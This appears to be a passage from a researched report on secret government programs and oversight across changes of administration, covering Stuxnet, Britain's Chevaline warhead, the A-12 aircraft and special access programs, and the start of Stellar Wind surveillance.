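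Few people could learn from the survey. Kirkpatrick did not forward it until November 20, 1961, according to a CIA historian's draft copied by the National Security Archive, a private research group. The historian also attacks the survey as inaccurate. In January, John McCone, the new CIA director, sent the survey and the replies to the head of the president's intelligence advisory board. According to Scout Archives' *The Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation and Associated Documents*, the survey then sat in a safe in the director's office for 36 years. The National Security Archive got it released in February 1998.

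### The sabotage of Natanz

Security researchers gave the name Stuxnet to a malicious computer program they began studying in 2010. It targeted Natanz, the plant where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. The program interfered with the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed that everything was normal.

The fullest account of the handover comes from the New York Times reporter David Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. According to Sanger, the United States and Israel built the program together under the code name Olympic Games. The idea dated from 2006. The first attacks came in 2008 and had done only limited damage by the time President George W. Bush left office. A few days before the inauguration, Bush met Obama at the White House and urged him to preserve two secret programs, Olympic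 Games and the drone campaign in Pakistan, and Obama kept both.

Newspapers had already reported part of this. China Daily's *Bush reportedly rejected Israeli plea to raid Iran* (2009), an agency story based on a New York Times article, appeared on January 11, nine days before the inauguration. It reported that Bush had refused to help Israel bomb Natanz and had chosen covert sabotage, which the next president would take over. According to JTA, the Times left out some details at the government's request but did mention efforts to undermine Iranian computer systems. New legislators could therefore have learned enough from the press to ask about the program, even if nobody had briefed them.

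Once in office, Obama met the architects of Olympic Games in the Situation Room. According to Sanger, they updated him every few weeks and he authorized each next step. In the summer of 2010, the code escaped from Natanz through an engineer's computer and spread to the internet, where outsiders could analyze it.

Three people central to the program broke the news to Obama and Vice President Joe Biden: CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and General James Cartwright, who had helped present the original idea to Bush. Obama asked whether to shut the program down. The briefers suspected that Israel had modified the code, but did not know whether Americans had taken part. No one could tell Obama how much the Iranians had worked out. He said he didn't think the group had enough information, and let the attacks continue in the meantime.

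Nearly all of this rests on unnamed officials. Sanger interviewed American, European and Israeli participants over 18 months, and none would be named. Other anonymous officials confirmed the American and Israeli role to the Washington Post, in a story that the Press Herald reprinted. Sanger told PBS's *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs* that he had taken the outline to the government before publication and removed every technical detail it asked him to. The Justice Department also took the story seriously enough to investigate Cartwright over the leak, according to a news report in the CIA's *Iran Stuxnet Leak Probe* (2017). Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him.

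All this makes it very likely that the program existed and that Obama ran it, but it is much weaker evidence of what Bush told Obama in private. Sanger's chronology may also be wrong in one place. He wrote that an attack disabled almost 1,000 centrifuges within weeks of the escape. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case that borrows Sanger's title, reprints a 2010 analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security that dates the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. If both describe the same loss, the program had its greatest known success before Obama decided to continue it.

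### Whether Congress knew

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) states that no congressional committee was briefed before Stuxnet was used, and uses the case to argue for notifying legislators within 72 hours. It cites Sanger, but his article does not discuss briefings to Congress.

Senator John McCain supported the claim at the time, complaining in AFP's *US senator slams White House over cyber leaks* (2012) that the White House had "never" briefed lawmakers on the attack. But McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was not one of the Gang of Eight, so the White House could have told those eight legislators without his knowledge.

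Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was in a better position to know. Emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* quotes her as saying of Sanger's book, "You learn more from the book than I did as chairman". This suggests she had heard something, though not enough. It reveals little about the first attacks, because she became chair only in January 2009. At a press conference transcribed in the House Intelligence Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Security Information* (2012), she refused to say whether Congress should oversee cyberattacks on Iran. Her House counterpart, Mike Rogers, said both committees regularly reviewed covert action, but did not mention this operation.

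There is also evidence from before Obama's election. Reuters' *U.S. escalating covert operations against Iran* (2008) summarized a New Yorker article by Seymour Hersh, which reported that congressional leaders agreed in late 2007 to fund a major expansion of covert action against Iran. Bush had signed a finding that focused partly on Iran's nuclear ambitions, and sought up to $400 million. However, a passage of Hersh's article in Contrarienne's *Back To That Iran Thing* (2008) says the finding did not specify many of the activities under way. Hersh, too, relied on unnamed sources, and one administration official dismissed the article.

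The claim that no committee was briefed is therefore unproven. A few leaders probably knew that the CIA was trying to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, but no public evidence shows that any of them knew before the first attack that it would involve a computer weapon. It is also uncertain whether the law on covert action applied. As Malik and colleagues point out, the United States conducts cyberattacks under military as well as intelligence authority, and a military operation could have followed different rules.

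### Who could have said no

Kennedy and Obama both relied on briefers with a stake in the operations they described. Kennedy at least had a formal assessment from the Joint Chiefs, although the plan changed afterward. The people running Stuxnet explained its escape to Obama, and Sanger mentions no comparable outside review, though one may have taken place without his sources describing it.

Obama's program was easier to stop. The Cuban operation was building toward a single landing, with 1,500 armed men waiting in other countries. Olympic Games proceeded in small attacks, so Obama could have withheld approval for the next one without disbanding a force. He still faced pressure to continue. The United States had brought Israel into the program partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran, and Obama told aides that if the sabotage failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work.

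Kennedy was briefed on the invasion and had the power to cancel it, but his advisers did not give him a sound account of its chances. If Sanger's sources are right, Obama knew enough to decide whether to continue the attacks. He had less control over the weapon itself, since his briefers could not tell him who had changed the code, and he could not recall the code once it had spread.

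## Britain's Chevaline warhead program, 1967 to 1982

Chevaline was a secret program to help Britain's nuclear missiles get past the defenses around Moscow. It grew out of studies that began in 1967 under Harold Wilson, and it continued under Edward Heath, Wilson again, James Callaghan and Margaret Thatcher. Parliament learned its name and cost only in January 1980, when the bill had reached about £1 billion. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003) reports that even many Cabinet members in four governments did not know about it.

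A British government can change within a day of an election, but nearly all officials stay on to serve the new one, including the most senior civil servant in each department. Britain is therefore a good test of whether permanent staff can maintain oversight when governments change.

### The secret bomb of 1947

Chevaline had a precedent in Britain's first atomic bomb. In October 1946 two economic ministers in Clement Attlee's Labour government, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued unsuccessfully that the country could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million. According to the British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear decisions, a committee of Attlee and five other ministers, which met only once and did not include Dalton or Cripps, authorized work on the weapon itself on January 8, 1947.

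In May 1948 the minister of defence told the House of Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but declined to say more. The government hid the cost in the estimates, the spending plans that Parliament votes on, much as American officials had hidden the cost of the Manhattan Project.

The Conservatives under Winston Churchill won the election of October 1951. Officials briefed Churchill on the bomb on November 21, and on December 12 they explained how Attlee's governments had concealed its cost. Two days later he authorized a test in Australia. Churchill learned about the concealment within two months of taking office, but he put his questions about the financing to Sir Edward Bridges, who had helped to launch the project by coordinating the original decision as Attlee's cabinet secretary, the government's top civil servant. The British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations*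 includes their exchanges.

### What Chevaline was for

In 1963 Britain agreed to buy Polaris, an American submarine-launched missile, and fit it with British warheads. The Soviet Union was meanwhile building interceptors around Moscow that could destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions above the atmosphere. British planners believed their force had to be able to destroy Moscow, a standard known as the Moscow criterion. Parr (2013), in *The British Decision to Upgrade Polaris, 1970–4*, describes Prime Minister Edward Heath's acceptance of this standard as continuity in Britain's Cold War policy.

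The designers proposed to remove one warhead from each missile and use the weight saved for a device carrying decoys and other aids for penetrating missile defenses. The finished system could also maneuver its payload in space. The United States had a newer missile, Poseidon, but difficult negotiations with Washington led Britain to develop its own upgrade, according to the National Security Archive.

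Some officials doubted that Britain needed to threaten Moscow. David Young, who worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence from 1971 to 1973, recalled their argument that threatening to destroy Minsk might be enough to deter an attack on Britain, and that the existing missiles could already destroy that city. He was speaking at a meeting of former ministers, officials and historians, transcribed in the British Academy's *Cabinets and the Bomb workshop (2007)*. A working party examined the question, but the historian Peter Hennessy, who chaired the meeting, noted that none of its doubts seemed to have reached the ministers who approved the program.

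### From Wilson to Thatcher

In December 1967 Wilson's committee on nuclear policy considered whether to improve Polaris. The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office supported the improvements, but the Treasury and the Department for Economic Affairs wanted to abandon nuclear weapons. The committee ordered more studies. In July 1968 Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an inquiry into the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, warned that the improvements would bring "additional open-ended expenditure".

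Heath inherited the studies in June 1970. In September 1973, with the research money due to run out at the end of the month, he met his foreign secretary, defence secretary and chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister). The four provided more money, and on October 30 they approved full development. The chancellor, Anthony Barber, objected to the expense, but the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, prevailed. The program, until then called Super Antelope, was soon renamed Chevaline.

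Wilson returned to office in March 1974. A month later, after talking to Callaghan, now foreign secretary, and Denis Healey, the chancellor, he approved a nuclear test in Nevada that Heath's government had planned. Callaghan and Healey had both served in Wilson's previous government, Healey as defence secretary when the studies began. This handover was easier than Truman's because the incoming ministers already knew much of the secret. The full Cabinet did not receive Wilson's paper explaining the test until September, more than three months after the explosion.

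Labour's manifesto for the October 1974 election renounced "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". On November 20, Wilson told the Cabinet that the planned improvements to Polaris were "relatively cheap" and did not involve new missiles. Some ministers dissented, but the Cabinet agreed to keep the force. In a review of Kristan Stoddart's research on these years, Parr reports that Wilson admitted to a "little bit of modernization" but prevented an informed discussion.

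The same review repeats a more serious allegation, that Healey was deliberately left out of discussions of the program during the budget cuts of 1975. Parr thinks this needs further investigation. If it is true, Wilson's government withheld information about a fast-growing program from the minister responsible for public spending, who had known about the program for years.

Callaghan took over from Wilson in April 1976 without an election. That December, spending cuts required for a loan from the International Monetary Fund briefly put the program at risk. In 1977, when the estimated cost had risen to £810 million, Callaghan and a small group of ministers decided to carry on. The nuclear policy committee seriously discussed cancellation in 1978, but the program continued.

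Thatcher also relied on a small committee, including when deciding to replace Polaris with another American missile, Trident. She told the full Cabinet in July 1980, on the day of the public announcement. John Nott, then trade secretary, asked whether the Cabinet should have been briefed on such an important decision. He recalled, in an article by the historian Catherine Haddon, that nobody supported him and that the discussion took about 30 seconds. When the government later chose a newer version of Trident, Nott was defence secretary and insisted on a full briefing for the Cabinet, which took place in January 1982.

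### Reasons for secrecy

The governments had different reasons for keeping Chevaline secret. Stoddart argues that Wilson feared the members of his own party who wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons. Officials under Heath worried that Washington might cut off the nuclear information Britain depended on. Young recalled warnings that certain questions would upset Admiral Rickover, the head of the American nuclear navy. The governments also had a good military reason to hide how the decoys worked, since the Soviet Union could have adapted its defenses.

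None of this required keeping the program's existence and cost from the Cabinet. Soviet intelligence evidently knew something was happening, because Russian trawlers repeatedly turned up where the Royal Navy was testing the system. Young thought unnecessary secrecy had helped people "drive decisions in the way that they want to", and recalled that Treasury officials and others were frustrated because they could not get answers. Nott thought the later secrecy about Trident was completely unnecessary too.

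### The papers a new minister cannot see

A British convention made it harder for new ministers to learn about their predecessors' decisions. Hansard's *Cabinet papers* (1980) reproduces the guidance, which Thatcher's government published. After an election, ministers are not allowed to see unpublished papers written by predecessors from a different party, and officials may also have to withhold the advice they gave those predecessors. The main aim is to protect former ministers from political embarrassment.

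The convention has no basis in statute. A minister quoted in Hansard's *Government documents* said it was already established by 1929. According to Hansard (1999), it still applied after the 1997 change of government, when departments followed the 1980 text.

The guidance allows for policies that have to continue, but leaves officials to work out how. They may give the new minister a general account of earlier policy, or show the minister a report that still requires action. If a former minister was personally involved, they can write a summary of the issue and what the government did. Officials would normally have told Wilson in 1974 that Chevaline existed and what it was expected to cost, but the convention kept Barber's objections from him. In 1979 it would also have kept Thatcher from learning what ministers had said when they discussed cancellation the year before. A summary might mention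 such doubts, but the civil servants writing it had often advised the previous government to go ahead.

There were ways around the rule. Hansard's *Government papers disclosure* (1983) confirms that former ministers could consult papers they had seen in office. If that also held in 1974, Wilson and Healey could have reread their own files on the early studies. Carrington, who had promoted the upgrade under Heath, returned in 1979 as Thatcher's foreign secretary. On his last day in office, Callaghan instructed officials to give Thatcher a secret study of how to replace Polaris. Parr describes this as a break with precedent and attributes it to Callaghan's eagerness for Britain to buy Trident.

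New Zealand, which also has a parliamentary government and a permanent civil service, lets ministers see the previous government's Cabinet records if they keep them confidential. *Access to information of a previous administration* (2023), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, explains that government is a continuing process and that ministers should be able to consider precedent. This right does not cover departmental papers, so a new minister might still have trouble tracing a secret program's history, but the Cabinet records would at least show what the previous government had decided.

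### How the cost grew

The estimates below come from the British Academy's chronology and a speech by Robert Sheldon (Hansard, 1984), chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons.

| Date of estimate | Cost as stated at the time | Cost at 1972 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | £175 million | £175 million |
| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | Not given |
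| 1977 | £810 million | £494 million |
| January 1980 | About £1,000 million | £530 million |

Very high inflation in the 1970s accounts for much of the increase in Chevaline's cost, but at constant prices the cost still roughly tripled. The later £1,000 million estimate given to the Public Accounts Committee also mixes prices, because it adds money already spent to future costs at September 1980 prices, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard.

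On these figures, nearly all the real growth had happened by 1977, three years before Parliament learned the total. During this period the government funded the work for only three to six months at a time, and Parr notes a suggestion that Wilson's secretiveness may have raised the cost. There were also technical reasons. Frank Panton, a senior scientist on the project, told the British Academy meeting that Aldermaston had never managed anything like it and that a contractor responsible for a vital part had failed.

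Continuity among officials had advantages. Panton estimated that each new government in the 1960s took six months to a year to reach a decision on nuclear weapons, while the scientists kept working. If the staff had dispersed at every change of government, Britain might have lost skills it could not afford to rebuild. Officials also made sure each prime minister had the chance to cancel Chevaline.

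Almost everyone who knew enough to question the cost was inside the government, and many had a stake in the program. Barber and the Treasury could object, but they could not appeal to an informed Cabinet or Parliament. Ronald Mason, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser from 1977, concluded that Chevaline was taking too many technical resources from other weapons and that Britain should never again attempt a purely national missile program. His view influenced the choice of Trident, but by then Chevaline was nearly finished.

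### Parliament finds out

In June 1979 the new defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons only that the government would continue "the programme to modernise the present Polaris force" (Hansard, 1979). In a Commons debate on January 24, 1980, he revealed the name Chevaline, what the system did and its estimated cost of £1,000 million. He believed the debate was the first in the Commons on nuclear weapons policy for 15 years. He pointed out that the last Conservative government had pressed ahead with the program and that Labour had continued it, and he judged that it had reached a stage where he could say more (Hansard, 1980).

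William Rodgers, replying for Labour, complained that members often had to go to Washington to find out what was happening in London. He said Parliament and the public needed far more information, although his own party had kept Chevaline secret for five years.

A week later Pym refused to give the cost for each year because the figures might reveal the project's timetable (Hansard, 1980). In May another minister also refused, but identified the part of the defense estimates that contained the money (Hansard, 1980). Parliament had been voting money for Chevaline all along, but could not identify it within a much larger total.

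The Public Accounts Committee criticized the program in a 1982 report. Sheldon told the Commons two years later that the committee was concerned with financial control and had not judged whether Britain needed the weapon. He said that it was unacceptable for the government to spend vast sums without accounting to Parliament, that the project was running five years late, and that members of the Cabinet had been "completely unaware" of it. That last claim is overstated for the Cabinet of November 1974, which had heard about improvements to Polaris but had no way to follow the cost as it grew.

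Reporting improved. In July 1982 the Ministry of Defence sent the committee a list of 24 projects with authorized spending above £200 million, and a separate table of nuclear projects. Sheldon gave the threshold as £100 million, but the ministry's account in Hansard (1987) is more detailed and probably right. From 1983 the ministry also flagged projects that were likely to pass the threshold, once their early design work had cost more than £10 million.

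The most useful change for a future program like Chevaline applied to projects too secret for the list. According to Hansard's *Major projects expenditure*, the ministry would tell the National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, about such a project by the time it would otherwise have been listed. The auditors would have continuing access to the papers, and their head, the comptroller and auditor general, would decide when to inform the committee's chairman. Someone outside the department who did not lose office at an election could therefore see the history of a program's costs. However, the arrangement set no deadline for informing the chairman and did not mention briefing the chairman's successor.

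Members of Parliament still complain that they cannot examine nuclear spending properly. The Ministry of Defence began publishing annual updates on its nuclear upgrades in 2011 but issued none for 2023 or 2024, according to *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), a campaigning paper by British Pugwash. In its report on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts, the Public Accounts Committee called for a new way to scrutinize nuclear programs, which cost £10.9 billion that year, or 18 percent of the defense budget (UK Defence Journal, *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*).

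## The A-12 attack aircraft and the law on special access programs, 1987 to 1994

As Britain's Ministry of Defence began listing its largest projects for Parliament, the Pentagon was making more of its work secret. The best-known secret programs of the 1980s produced stealth aircraft, whose shape directs radar waves away from the receiver. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, writes that only eight members of Congress knew about them, much as seven had known about the atomic bomb in 1944. The eight came from the armed services and defense appropriations committees.

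Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, insisted on keeping even the cost of the stealth bomber secret. Senator John Glenn warned him that the secrecy was weakening support for the program in Congress. In 1986 Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and its senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, wrote to Weinberger asking for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber and a new cruise missile. They accepted that some programs had to be secret, but wanted as much of the defense effort as possible in the open. Weinberger released some of the figures. Congress then created section 119 in the defense authorization act of 1987, which required annual reports on special access programs (SAPs).

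### What the auditors found

Congress also ordered an audit of how the Pentagon created these programs. In *Special Access Programs*, published in May 1988, the GAO found that the Pentagon had no clear definition of a SAP and could not determine how many it had. The Pentagon kept no complete list, citing security, and no single office knew about every program. Pentagon rules allowed a SAP only where normal security measures were not enough, but officials had justified programs as sensitive without showing that normal measures would fail.

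A new administration took office eight months later. Unless someone had compiled a list by then, the new secretary of defense would have had to ask each military service which programs he had inherited.

A second audit, which the GAO summarized publicly in May 1989, examined about 30 programs to develop and buy weapons. It found that oversight had improved, with eight audit and inspection agencies reviewing such programs, up from two in 1978. But auditors still had trouble getting access to programs promptly, and the Air Force and Navy did not routinely file required yearly reports with the Pentagon official who checked compliance. The two services also used contracts that kept out the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected security at contractors' plants. The number of these contracts rose from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987.

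The GAO recommended that the secretary receive a report at least once a year on who was breaking the rules. The Pentagon preferred to report "as needed", but the GAO replied that the long history of missing reports showed that this approach was not working.

Keeping inspectors out could also make a program less secure. The GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) found that Lockheed managed its special access documents badly, even though it did well with its ordinary classified documents, which had outside inspections twice a year.

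### A fixed price for an unproven aircraft

The A-12 was a special access program from the beginning. In 1984 the deputy secretary of defense told the Navy to develop it as a stealthy replacement for the A-6 Intruder, a carrier-based bomber. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy awarded the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics on January 13, 1988. The companies were to build eight test aircraft and fly the first in June 1990. The Navy and Marine Corps planned to buy 858 aircraft in all.

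The contract had a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. According to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991), the government would pay all costs up to the target, 60 percent of any costs between the target and the ceiling, and nothing above the ceiling. These terms were meant to control costs, but they gave the contractors a reason to make optimistic cost estimates, because the Navy reimbursed 80 percent of their costs each month and would have to cut those payments once an official estimate put the total above the ceiling.

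The design was too ambitious for a fixed price. The contractors lacked experience with the composite materials that stealth required, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). One Pentagon analyst thought they were also reluctant to share technology because they were competing against each other to build an Air Force fighter.

George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, and Dick Cheney became secretary of defense in March. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, arrived that summer. The Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, had run the A-12 program since 1986 and was supposed to stay until the first flight. Cheney knew about the program, unlike Truman, who had to find out about the atomic bomb after becoming president. In December 1989, with the Soviet threat shrinking, Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft,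 including the A-12, but he lacked an accurate account of the A-12's condition.

### The warnings

Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's own cost analyst, had been warning of trouble since early 1989. She analyzed the contractors' monthly cost reports, according to a 2013 teaching case by David Christensen and Robin Boneck for the accountants' association IMA. Analysts like her divide the planned cost of the finished work by its actual cost. A ratio of 0.8 means that each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and dividing the project's budget by the ratio gives a rough forecast of the final cost. If performance is getting worse, a ratio averaged over the whole project gives a lower forecast than one based on the last few months.

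D'Angelo's office had her put the lowest forecast, based on the whole-project average, in her written reports. Her supervisor told investigators that this was to give the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". She also gave Elberfeld higher estimates, including one in a July 1989 footnote that was about $200 million above the ceiling. Elberfeld kept reporting lower figures to his superiors, and later said he had expected the contractors to improve. By late 1990 the whole-project ratio was only 0.71.

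D'Angelo had full access to the program's cost data, but Tom Hafer, a budget analyst in the Pentagon comptroller's office, did not. Hafer visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989 and found that the company had completed less than half the tooling needed to start production. He sent the Navy about six pages of questions, but the program office refused to send written answers because the A-12 was a special access program. He had to read the answers in the office without taking notes. D'Angelo showed him figures she was under orders not to discuss and gave a slight nod.

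Hafer concluded that the program would run at least $500 million over the ceiling. His office drafted a budget decision to reflect this, but withdrew it after Betti and the secretary of the Navy objected. Accounts differ on whether the draft projected a delay of one year or two.

Security rules also hindered the cost analysts advising Cheney's review. When they visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to leave their notes with the company for a security check, and one set disappeared. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the procedure followed the regulations, but objected to letting a contractor control the work of the officials overseeing it. An analyst from the same group asked D'Angelo whether she had any estimates besides the official ones. She said yes, but she had been told to hand over only the official figures, and the analyst didn't ask to see the others.

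The Pentagon office best placed to catch the problem could not see the A-12's cost data until more than two years after the contract began. Gary Christle headed this small staff, which reviewed cost reports on large contracts. According to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba 2026), a memoir by one of his analysts, secrecy kept the A-12 out of the staff's routine work. The Navy sent the A-12 reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense every quarter, but that office stored them under special access rules. Christle's staff gained access on March 26, 1990, and within a day or two he estimated that the program would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling.

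### The assurance to Congress

Cheney heard of Christle's estimate only in passing. At a briefing on March 28, Christle's superior mentioned a possible overrun of a few hundred million dollars, and on April 5 he raised the figure to $1 billion. Betti did not press the point. He told investigators that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Betti telephoned the heads of the two companies, who reassured him, and on April 17 he sent Cheney their views without his own staff's estimate.

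On April 26 Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee that the A-12 was a good system and that it "appears to be reasonably well-handled at this point". He cut the planned purchase to 620 aircraft but kept the program.

By early May the contractors had admitted to Elberfeld that they would probably exceed the ceiling. He wanted to tell Gerald Cann, the Navy's top acquisition official, but Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly refused to take Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". The briefing shrank to a two-page paper and then to one page, and Elberfeld kept quiet at the meeting with Cann. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors formally reported that the aircraft would be late, miss some specifications, and exceed the ceiling by more than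 they could absorb.

### The Beach inquiry

In July the secretary of the Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, one of the service's senior lawyers, to find out why Cheney had been misinformed. Beach's team collected about 9,000 documents and interviewed 60 people. His report of November 28, 1990, found that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. The contractors' cost systems worked and analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers had not relied on this information. Beach called Elberfeld's projections unreasonably optimistic but accepted that he had repeatedly told his superiors about major challenges.

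The Pentagon's inspector general considered Beach's account accurate and adopted all his recommendations. Christle had served on Beach's team and drafted its recommendations on cost control, so the inspector general's agreement makes the report more convincing. But the inspector general and Beach's team disagreed about Betti. The team considered his conduct appropriate, according to Abba, who thought Betti had done more than any predecessor to make cost matter. The inspector general thought Betti should have made the Navy and the contractors show where Christle was wrong. Betti resigned in December.

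Secrecy does not explain why the Navy ignored D'Angelo, because Elberfeld and his staff were cleared for the program and had her figures. They were protecting naval aviation's top priority, and the contractors wanted their monthly payments. Michael Rich (1991), a RAND vice president, called the A-12 the latest in a long list of failures across the services in his newspaper article *Canceling A-12 Was Bold but Insufficient*, and blamed the way the Pentagon bought weapons. GAO's *Lasting Change in Weapons Acquisition* similarly argued that sponsors would be candid about costs and risks only if the system rewarded candor and penalized undue optimism.

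Secrecy did more harm outside the Navy. It slowed Hafer down and kept Christle's staff from seeing the data for two years. It also weakened Christle's warning, which Betti discounted partly because Christle was new to the program. If Christle had been reading the monthly reports since 1988, Betti could not have discounted it for that reason. Betti might still have preferred the Navy's figures, as he had when he opposed Hafer's estimate.

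The penalties did little to encourage candor. The Navy forced one admiral to retire, reassigned another and withdrew Elberfeld's promotion. But congressional investigators found that D'Angelo and Hafer had both received lower performance ratings. Hafer moved to missile programs and D'Angelo left the Pentagon. Christle later received a medal, partly for his work on the A-12.

### Cancellation and the lawsuit

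By December 1990 the Navy expected the contractors' costs to reach $7.5 billion, and the Pentagon's independent cost group estimated total development costs, including the government's own, at $10.6 billion. The aircraft was about 8,000 pounds overweight, and the first flight had slipped to September 1992. The contractors asked for $1.4 billion more. Cheney met his senior officials on January 5, 1991, and refused the request. "No one can tell me exactly how much more it will cost," he said. The Navy terminated the contract for default two days later.

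The government had spent nearly $2.7 billion without receiving a single aircraft. It had paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, and it demanded back the other $1.35 billion, which had paid for unfinished work. The contractors sued, partly blaming the Navy, which they said had withheld knowledge they needed. The case eventually reached the Supreme Court. The two sides did not settle until 2014, so four presidents had to deal with the contract after Reagan's administration signed it.

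### Timber Wind

The A-12 needed some secrecy, but Timber Wind, a program to develop a nuclear-powered rocket for intercepting ballistic missiles, may not have needed to be a special access program at all. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran Reagan's missile defense research, started Timber Wind in 1987 and budgeted about $139 million for it over five years. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists learned about the program from a leak and asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

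The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992) concluded that officials had not adequately justified the program's special access status. The organization's director had argued that the status would hide the technology's link to missile defense, keep the Soviet Union from copying it, and provide a head start. But unclassified studies had already discussed using this type of reactor for missile defense, and the Atomic Energy Act separately protected nuclear information. Officials were said to have examined the case closely, but when the auditors asked for supporting documents, they learned that none existed.

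A Pentagon official told the auditors that the project was also kept secret because some officials had worried the Soviet Union would think it violated the treaty limiting missile defenses. The inspector general did not find that the project violated the treaty, but rejected this concern as a ground for secrecy.

Pentagon officials disputed the conclusion, arguing that theory about the reactor was public but the effort to turn it into a weapon was not, and that this effort deserved protection. The auditors conceded that such decisions are largely subjective. But because only about 100 people knew the organization had started the program, few experts could question its safety or schedule. The director expected a working engine within three to five years, while experts estimated that the technology would need 17.

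Congress oversaw Timber Wind better than it did the A-12. Three staff members on the defense committees had access, and the committees held several hearings. In 1988 Congress ordered a review by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. In January 1991 the board recommended that the Pentagon lift the special access restrictions to allow open debate. The organization decided in May to lift them and began doing so in late June.

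The program moved to the Air Force in October 1991, and the Pentagon had almost no rules for such a transfer. The Air Force again put the technology under provisional special access controls, then dropped them. Because of the leak, it also refused to acknowledge that its new rocket program had once been Timber Wind. The inspector general pointed out that the executive order on classification forbade using secrecy to prevent embarrassment. The name change would have made it harder for an official or legislator arriving in those months to connect the new program with the old one's record. The Air Force program ended in 1994.

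### What the law missed

The 1987 law required the secretary of defense to tell Congress what each special access program cost. Cheney was wrong about what the A-12 would cost, so an honest report from him would have repeated the mistake. The law did not require the Pentagon to get an independent estimate, give its own cost analysts access to the program, or correct figures that changed between annual reports. Aspin cited press accounts of the overrun when he asked the inspector general to investigate in October 1990.

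Knowing that the program existed still helped Congress. In 1945 Albert Engel had to threaten to give a public speech to learn anything about the atomic bomb project. Aspin and a Republican colleague, Andy Ireland, could ask the inspector general and the GAO to examine the A-12, and could question officials at a hearing in December 1990, a month before the program was canceled.

Defenders of SAPs say these programs let small teams build weapons faster and more cheaply. Their favorite example is the F-117 stealth fighter, which Lockheed developed under extreme secrecy. *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs in the New Acquisition Environment* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996), a RAND study for the Air Force, tested this claim. It concluded that few other programs could or should fully reproduce the F-117's circumstances, but recommended using some of the F-117 program's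 management methods more widely, including delegating more authority.

The A-12 program was as secret as the F-117 program but produced no aircraft, so secrecy alone cannot explain the F-117's success. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the F-117, wrote in his memoirs that weapons needed protection but that secrecy should not serve "to cover up mistakes or to block oversight by outside agencies". The Pentagon's cost analysts can read a program's monthly reports without limiting its manager's freedom over the design.

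## Warrantless surveillance and briefings to a few members of Congress, 2001 to 2009

Stellar Wind was a surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Secrecy kept lawyers away from the program, just as it had kept cost analysts on the A-12 program away from figures that would have alarmed them. For more than a year and a half, one attorney wrote all the Justice Department's opinions supporting Stellar Wind. His successors, who took over within the same administration rather than because of an election, concluded that the law did not support part of the program.

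### What the program collected

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), it generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to collect from a wire inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to know whether the agency could do more. Its director, General Michael Hayden, replied that it could not under its existing powers and described what would help. According to a leaked working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), Cheney's counsel, David Addington, wrote the authorization for warrantless surveillance, which President Bush signed on October 4, 2001.

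The authorization covered the content of telephone calls and Internet messages, as well as their metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. The NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism to collect content, but it could collect metadata in bulk. Analysts traced the contacts of a suspect's number, and usually the contacts of those contacts.

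Through January 2007, the NSA targeted about 37,700 telephone numbers and Internet addresses for content collection, 92 percent of them foreign. It collected metadata far more broadly. In 2006 it estimated that its analysts would see only one in every four million telephone records in the database, according to the classified joint report by five Offices of Inspectors General (2009).

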